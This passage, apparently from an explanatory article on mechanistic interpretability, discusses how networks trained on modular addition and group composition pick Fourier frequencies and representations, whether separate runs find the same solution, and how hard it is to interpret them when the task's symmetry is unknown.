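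The margin also doesn't determine which frequencies come to dominate. For prime $p$, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor keeps all the sums correct and turns any frequency into any other. The task therefore favors no frequency, and which ones dominate depends on chance. Early in training, if a squaring neuron's parts at one frequency are aligned and have equal size $r$, gradient flow makes $r$ grow at a rate proportional to $r^2$. If $r$ starts at 0.011 for one frequency and 0.010 for another, the larger reaches 1 when the smaller is still below 0.1, so a 10% difference has become a tenfold one.

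In 2025, Daniel Kunin and co-authors used their theory of alternating gradient flows to explain how such networks train from small weights. The networks learn frequencies one after another, starting with those most strongly present in the input encoding of the numbers. When each number is a separate token, the encoding contains every frequency equally, so in the experiments described here the starting weights must determine which frequencies the network learns. A trained network's use of waves therefore reflects the task, but its particular frequencies depend mainly on its random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of training to group operations.

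### Do separate runs find the same solution?

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which the solutions follow common principles but differ in detail. Their networks for seven groups fitted the weak version. Across 50 runs on permutations of five objects, the sign and standard representations were the most common, some runs used others, and none used the six-dimensional one. The number of representations and the order in which they appeared also varied.

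Which representations a network learns is only partly a matter of chance. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn low-dimensional representations more often, but the standard representation was much more common than the other four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the number of neurons a complete circuit needs. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has five members, so its circuit needs $5^2=25$ neurons. The other representation needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations from fewest neurons to most also ranks them from most to least often learned.

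Modular addition networks that each used a single frequency would differ only by a relabelling of the numbers. Networks with five frequencies can differ in other ways. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and these fall into 68,211 classes, where relabelling can turn one choice into another only within the same class. The method used to explain one network therefore also works on another, but researchers have to measure the frequencies again.

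Networks learn similar algorithms under some changes to their design but not others. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) finds that transformers whose weights take only two or three values learn Fourier algorithms similar to those in ordinary transformers. But changing the attention or width can lead a network to learn the pizza algorithm instead of the clock algorithm, and many accurate networks use neither.

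### When nobody knows the symmetry

All these explanations relied on the analyst already knowing the group. Without that knowledge, an analyst could miss the structure in a task such as multiplication modulo a prime. The powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents modulo 4. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the task has the same kind of symmetry as addition. A network could use a single frequency in the exponents, but an analyst who looked for waves in the ordinary order would find that pattern spread over many frequencies.

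*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a few dominant frequencies in the weights are a good sign of grokking for addition, while for multiplication a better sign is that the waves are mostly cosines or mostly sines. A wave in the exponents has this property because negating a number either leaves the wave unchanged or reverses its sign. The paper also studies other modular operations and notes that exact circuit analysis is hard for these because not all of them have a known analytical algorithm.

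Methods that don't require knowing the group in advance have done less well. Generator-based searches cannot find a discrete symmetry, and the local interaction basis separated the frequencies of modular addition only in some networks. A plausible symmetry can also mislead. Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle, but it answers questions about them by ordinary addition.

If a task is only approximately symmetric, for example because it follows the group rule for 95% of its inputs, a perfectly symmetric network gets the other 5% wrong, and an accurate one must store the exceptions. The restricted and excluded losses could in principle separate the rule from the exceptions. The proof method would also still work wherever the deviation from symmetry is smaller than the correct answer's margin over the other answers. But both methods require an explicit description of the symmetric part,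 and checking the result exhaustively requires a complete list of inputs.

Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input, a small network, a deterministic task and a complete mathematical theory of that task. They still reached a different conclusion from researchers who had studied the same networks earlier. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic deep learning to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, which would make modular addition a poor guide to what such a theory predicts for larger networks.
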